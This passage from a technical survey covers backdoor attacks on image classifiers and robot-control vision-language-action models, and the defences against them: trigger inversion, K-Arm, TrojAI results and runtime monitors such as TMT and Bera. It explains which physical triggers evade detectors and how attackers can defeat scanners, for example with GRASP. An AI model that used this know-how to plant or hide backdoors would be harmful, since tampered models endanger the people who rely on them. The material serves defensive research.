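| *FlowHijack*, object state | 64.4 | 100 | 73.1 | 91.1 |

The white block worked well as a trigger with both methods. When the trigger was an object's state, *BadVLA*'s method barely worked on two suites. It scored 11.2 percent on the Goal suite, only a little above the 5.6 percent of tasks that the same model failed without a trigger.

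An and colleagues suggest that this happens because a good visual encoder represents an upright cup and an upside-down one similarly, while *BadVLA* has to separate the two representations. A white block is unlike anything in a clean picture, so images containing it should be easier to separate from clean ones. Their own attack leaves the difference between representations small and trains the action-generating part of the model to respond to it. The Long figures should be read with caution, because the model adapted from *BadVLA* already failed a quarter of those tasks without the trigger.

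The learned trigger could be quite specific. In tests on the Goal suite, an upside-down cup made the robot fail at least 95 percent of the time in three places and at sizes from half to twice the original. At 1 percent of the original size, it caused failure only 21 percent of the time. When the same cup stood upright or lay on its side, about 10 percent of tasks failed. An attacker who uses such natural-looking triggers risks accidental activation, since anyone may leave a drawer open or put a lid on a cup.

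An and colleagues also ran the attack on a real Franka arm. They describe the gripper missing an ink bottle when a white bag was in the background, and missing a bowl when a nearby cup had its lid on. They report that the backdoored models consistently failed when the trigger was present, but give no success rates or numbers of trials for either case.

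## Finding a visible trigger in a trained model

Someone who receives a trained model often can't see its training data, so they can't check the pictures for stickers. They can instead search the model for a trigger, much as an attacker does with a surrogate model. For each label, they look for a mask and pattern that force the model to output that label, then check whether one label is suspiciously easy to force. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and most later versions build on *Neural Cleanse*.

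### Searching for the smallest trigger

The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean pictures and enough computing power. The search has three steps:

1. Pick a label $y$ and treat it as the attacker's target. Search for the smallest trigger that makes the model give $y$ to clean pictures of every other class.
2. Repeat this for every label, which produces one candidate trigger per label.
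3. Compare the candidates' sizes. If one is much smaller than the rest, flag the model as backdoored and its label as the target.

The first step solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $X$ is the set of clean pictures from other classes and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask's values. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. This is joint optimisation, carried out by the defender.

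Without the second term, the search would be useless, because a mask of 1 everywhere and a pattern that shows a bird would get any picture classified as "bird", even by a clean model. The penalty keeps shrinking a mask value as long as a small cut raises the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit, so only the pixels that matter to the classification remain in the mask.

The defender can optimise the trigger's location more easily than the attacker can. The defender never has to physically make the trigger, so the mask can partly cover a pixel and gradient descent can move the mask gradually.

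A backdoor limits the size of the smallest mask that produces its target label. If a 3 by 3 white square reliably produces that label, a mask of size 9 is enough, and the search may find a smaller one if the model responds to part of the square. The other labels have no such trigger and usually require a much larger mask.

The defender tests whether a label's mask is unusually small by measuring how far its size is from the median and dividing by the median of those distances across all labels, as *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* explains for a similar test. *Neural Cleanse* flags a model when a small mask scores above 2. Suppose ten labels need masks of size 9, 50, 55, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70, 72 and 75. The median is 63 and the median distance from it is 7.5, so the first label scores $54/7.5=7.2$ and the next smallest scores 1.7. Using medians keeps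 an unusual label from distorting the standard used to judge it.

### Scanning models with many labels

Running one search per label is slow when a model has many labels. It takes far longer if the backdoor works only on images from one class, because the defender then has to try every pair of source and target labels, which is 999,000 pairs for a model with 1,000 labels.

The obvious shortcut is to run every search briefly and continue only with the most promising labels. But the true target can start badly. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that this shortcut classified only 58 percent of models correctly on average. Their own method, K-Arm, treats the labels like a row of slot machines, where a gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against trying the others. After two rounds on every label,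 it usually continues with the label that has the highest score

$$A=\frac{\lVert m_1\rVert_1-\lVert m\rVert_1}{t}+\frac{\beta}{\lVert m\rVert_1}$$

where $m_1$ is the first mask that worked for that label, $m$ is the current one, $t$ is the time spent on the label and $\beta$ is 100,000. (The paper prints the two masks in the opposite order, but its explanation requires this one.) In 30 percent of rounds, K-Arm picks a label at random instead.

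K-Arm moves on from a label that stops improving. Suppose that in ten seconds one label's mask shrinks from 2,000 to 1,000 and another's from 900 to 880. The first label scores $100+100=200$ and the second $2+114=116$, so K-Arm continues with the first, although its mask is still larger.

K-Arm skips labels that the model seldom ranks highly on clean pictures, which cut the number of ImageNet labels to search from 1,000 to 20. For pairs of classes, it also runs the search in the reverse direction, because a small change turns either of two similar-looking classes into the other, whereas a planted trigger works in only one direction.

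On seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet models, K-Arm classified all 14 correctly, taking an average of 224 seconds each. *Neural Cleanse* took about 61 hours per model and classified 71 percent correctly. Shen and colleagues also scanned models from TrojAI, IARPA's backdoor-detection programme. These models' triggers were plain coloured polygons. In three of the four rounds, the full version of K-Arm classified about 89 to 91 percent of models correctly, taking less than six minutes each.

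The longer search in *Neural Cleanse* doesn't make it more accurate. Shen and colleagues found that searching every label thoroughly turns up small natural features that work like triggers, which causes false alarms. K-Arm still misses some backdoors. In about a tenth of the backdoored models they examined, the true target never ended up with the smallest mask.

### Searching without a mask

The size penalty doesn't distinguish a small, strong mask from a large, faint one. A mask of 1 on nine pixels and a mask of 0.1 on 90 pixels both have size 9. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, showed that *Neural Cleanse* often produces large, faint masks. In a CIFAR-10 model trained without a backdoor, its trigger for making the model classify aeroplanes as dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and worked 66 percent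 of the time. The search can also get stuck because it has to adjust both $m$ and $p$, which are multiplied together.

Tao and colleagues dropped the mask. Each pixel value gets two numbers, one for brightening it and one for darkening it:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x+\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+}+1\big)-\tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-}+1\big)\Big)$$

The function $\tanh$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, so each term lies between 0 and 255. Because $\tanh$ is nearly flat at both ends, the change is already less than one level at $b=-3$. A penalty on the total change pushes most pixels onto the lower flat end, where they barely change, while a few pixels change a lot. The new search found a trigger of only 39 pixels that made the model classify aeroplanes as dogs 83 percent of the time.

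On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, *Neural Cleanse* changed about half of each picture and succeeded 42 percent of the time on average. The search without a mask changed between 432 and 822 of roughly 50,000 pixels, succeeded 62 percent of the time and took half as long. Adding this search to K-Arm raised its accuracy on the TrojAI polygons by 2 percentage points, from about 90 percent.

### Why sunglasses and bandanas escape

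A white square in a fixed corner is a nearly ideal case for trigger inversion. The square is small, so the mask recovered for the target label is small too. The square also covers the same pixels in every image, as the recovered mask does.

An everyday object used as a trigger meets neither condition. If sunglasses cover 5 percent of a face photograph 224 pixels wide, the backdoor guarantees only that a mask of about 2,500 pixels will work. A mask that size may not stand out, since Tao and colleagues forced a wrong label in clean ImageNet models with far fewer pixels. Sunglasses also move with the face, while the search has to find one pattern that works in the same place in every photograph.

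Wenger and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* and three other defences on their face-recognition models, using the six objects that had worked as triggers. The first column of figures gives the percentage of backdoored models that *Neural Cleanse* flagged, and the other columns give the percentage of triggered pictures that each defence caught.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
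|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |

With one model for each of ten target labels, 60 percent probably means six models, so small differences in the first column mean little. The overall result is still bad for the defender, because even white tape, about as plain as a trigger can be, went undetected in most models. The low detection rates for sunglasses and the bandana fit the argument about size, but the tattoos were small and *Neural Cleanse* still missed them every time. The tattoos' position varied between photographs, which may have mattered, but the dots also moved with the face, so the failure remains partly unexplained.

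The other three defences failed because physical triggers resemble ordinary picture content. Activation Clustering groups training pictures by the neurons they activate, on the assumption that poisoned pictures will form a separate group. In these models, the activations for clean and triggered pictures were correlated, with coefficients from 0.33 to 0.86. Wenger and colleagues suggest that the model already has features for real objects but not for an artificial block of pixels. The defence wrongly flagged 58 to 74 percent of clean pictures and caught a smaller share of the poisoned ones.

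Spectral Signatures looks for statistical outliers in the model's internal values, so it relies on much the same assumption. When Wenger and colleagues removed the pictures it flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2 percent.

STRIP works while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with random clean ones and checks whether the predicted label changes. A bright digital square remains visible after blending and keeps forcing the target label, so STRIP detects it. A bandana fades into the mixture, so the label changes as it would for a clean picture.

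### From a recovered pattern to a wearable object

A defender who knows that the trigger is probably something a person could wear can use that knowledge. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, first recover a rough pattern $v$ by solving

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+v),\,y\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\lVert v\rVert_1\Big].$$

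The total variation term $\mathrm{TV}(v)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it favours solid shapes over scattered dots, so the pattern looks more like an object.

They then compare the pattern with 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. For each object, they find the position and size that best match the pattern, paste the object there on clean faces, and count how often the network gives the suspected label. The object that produces this label most often becomes the main candidate for the trigger.

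Raj and colleagues planted 50 backdoors, each with a different accessory. Their method put an object of the right type and colour among its top five candidates 74 percent of the time. Trying every object at many positions and sizes, without a recovered pattern, succeeded 56 percent of the time. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, these rates fell to 68 and 38 percent, so the pattern helps more when there are more objects to rule out. Removing the total-variation term, which makes the method roughly the same as that of *Neural Cleanse*, lowered its success rate on the original collection from 74 to 66 percent.

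The method is better at identifying a likely trigger than at determining whether a network has been backdoored. In a test on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, Raj and colleagues report catching 94 percent of the backdoored ones but also flagging half of the clean ones. They attribute the flags on clean networks to accidental backdoors, meaning accessories that cause misclassification even in a clean network. That may be right, but with so many clean networks flagged, a defender can learn little from a flag about whether someone tampered with the model.

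The test was also fairly easy for the defender. The collection held the same five types of accessory that the attacker used, though not the same items, so it would have had no match for a tattoo used as a trigger. Both sides also pasted their objects into image files.

Another way to cope with large triggers is to stop judging labels by mask size. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a detector for versions of CLIP adapted with learned prompts, reconstructs a trigger for every class and scores the class by how often its trigger works and how low the loss gets. The score is

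$$S=z_{\text{success}}-z_{\text{loss}},$$

where each $z$ measures how many standard deviations the class lies from the average. The detector flags the model if the top class's score is at least two standard deviations above the average score. A large trigger can still stand out on this test, provided that the search can reconstruct it.

### Whether optimised triggers are harder to find

Optimising a small patch's colours does not hide it from a search based on mask size. The penalty counts only the pixels the mask covers, so the target label needs a mask of at most 9 pixels whether the 3 by 3 patch is an optimised pattern or a white square. If an attacker uses optimisation to shrink the patch, the label stands out more.

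Spreading the trigger across the picture hides it much better. In Li, Zhai and colleagues' tests, *Neural Cleanse* disabled the plain square but not the optimised whole-picture pattern. This is more likely because the pattern covers more of the picture than because of how the attacker chose it. *Neural Cleanse* also failed to detect models backdoored with WaNet's slight warping, which scored between 1.0 and 1.7 on four datasets.

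Even that protection depends on how good the search is. Tao and colleagues' method gave the same four WaNet models scores between 2.3 and 3.2, so it flagged them all. The researchers found that the models had learned simple cues such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. An attacker who plants a subtle trigger may therefore also create a cruder one by accident.

An attacker who controls training can interfere with the search more directly. K-Arm skips labels that look unpromising, so Shen and colleagues trained models to give the target label a low score on clean pictures. Detection fell from 100 to 40 percent, but the models' accuracy also fell, from 80 to 66 percent, which a user would notice. Reese and colleagues describe a subtler method called GRASP. In an ordinary backdoored model, the output changes slowly around a triggered picture, so a nearly correct trigger almost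 works and the search can follow the gradient to the real one. GRASP changes training so that the search can no longer use the gradient this way, and the backdoor gets past gradient-based detectors while remaining just as effective.

None of these studies compared trigger inversion on a plain and an optimised patch of the same size in otherwise identical models. The evidence so far suggests that a trigger's size, whether it moves between pictures and how much the attacker controls training matter more to a defender than whether the attacker optimised the trigger's colours.

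### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The TrojAI programme tested detectors on a far larger scale. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image classification to language, about half of them with backdoors. The image triggers were mostly polygons, and a model could contain up to four of them. Others were colour filters, such as a sepia tone, that cover the whole picture and so defeat methods that look for a compact patch.

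In their final report, Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. The main alternative is to look for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is much faster and works well on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but the signal gets lost in large models.

Object detectors made the search harder because the defender also has to consider which box to attack. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, when the limit was ten minutes. The ODSCAN scanner cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early. Patches are the main concern for object detectors because few other triggers are practical on physical objects. But an attacker can train a detector to ignore patches that only resemble the trigger, so a search that recovers only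 an approximate pattern will miss the backdoor.

A defender who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can weaken a backdoor, but always reduce clean accuracy somewhat and can't guarantee that nothing is left. If the model had no backdoor, the defender loses that accuracy for no benefit. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from and monitoring while the model runs.

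### Watching a robot while it runs

Monitoring is especially useful for robots because a robot-control model has no fixed list of labels to search. *TMT* learns what normal operation looks like from runs without a trigger. It then checks whether the tokens entering the model resemble those from normal runs. It also predicts how the tokens should change from one layer to the next and measures the error. If either result is too unusual, it raises an alarm.

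The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others. The table compares it with *TrustVLA*. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Attack and trigger | TMT, attacks caught | TMT, false alarms | TrustVLA, attacks caught | TrustVLA, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, white patch | 100 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6 |
| GoBA, box with a warning label | 83.4 | 8.6 | 18.0 | 50.9 |
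| DropVLA, red dot and the word "carefully" | 73.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both detectors caught the white patch as soon as it appeared. *BadVLA*'s first training stage makes this easy by separating triggered pictures from clean ones inside the model. The box is harder to detect because the robot picks it up and puts it down with movements that would be normal in another task. The difference in detection therefore reflects the attack's goal and training as well as the trigger's appearance.

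On a real robot arm, *TMT* detected every GoBA attack in two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's own state did the same, which suggests that this test was easy.

In the same study, the researchers tried to remove the backdoors. A frozen copy of the model chose actions from clean pictures, and they trained a second copy to choose the same actions whether or not the trigger was present. In simulation, the success rate on triggered tasks rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 percent, while clean performance fell by at most 2.2 points. But this training needs pictures that contain the trigger, so the defender must already have found it or something close to it.

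Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, avoid retraining by erasing the trigger from the camera picture. Their system, Bera, compares each visual token $b$ with tokens from successful clean runs, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It marks a token as suspicious if

$$(b-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(b-\mu)>\tau.$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean tokens vary little, which are also the directions that make good triggers in the linear theory. Bera keeps only the suspicious tokens that also receive unusual attention in the model's deeper layers. It then blanks out the image regions those tokens cover, and a second network fills them in from their surroundings.

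Bera was tested on real robots against a checkerboard trigger that covered 10 percent of the view and caused unsafe movements, such as hitting a table. On OpenVLA, it cut the attack success rate from 90–97 percent to 3–7 percent across four tasks, while clean performance dropped by at most one trial in 30. With UNICORN, a defence based on trigger inversion, the attack still succeeded 47 to 93 percent of the time.

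Preventing the unsafe movement doesn't always let the robot complete its proper task. With another model, DexGraspVLA, the robot completed that task in 74 percent of triggered trials after Bera cleaned the picture, compared with 34 percent for the next best defence. Bera was also less effective against a red bottle cap than against the checkerboard or a plain round block. Li and colleagues think this is because a bottle cap belongs in a scene where a robot is reaching for a drink.
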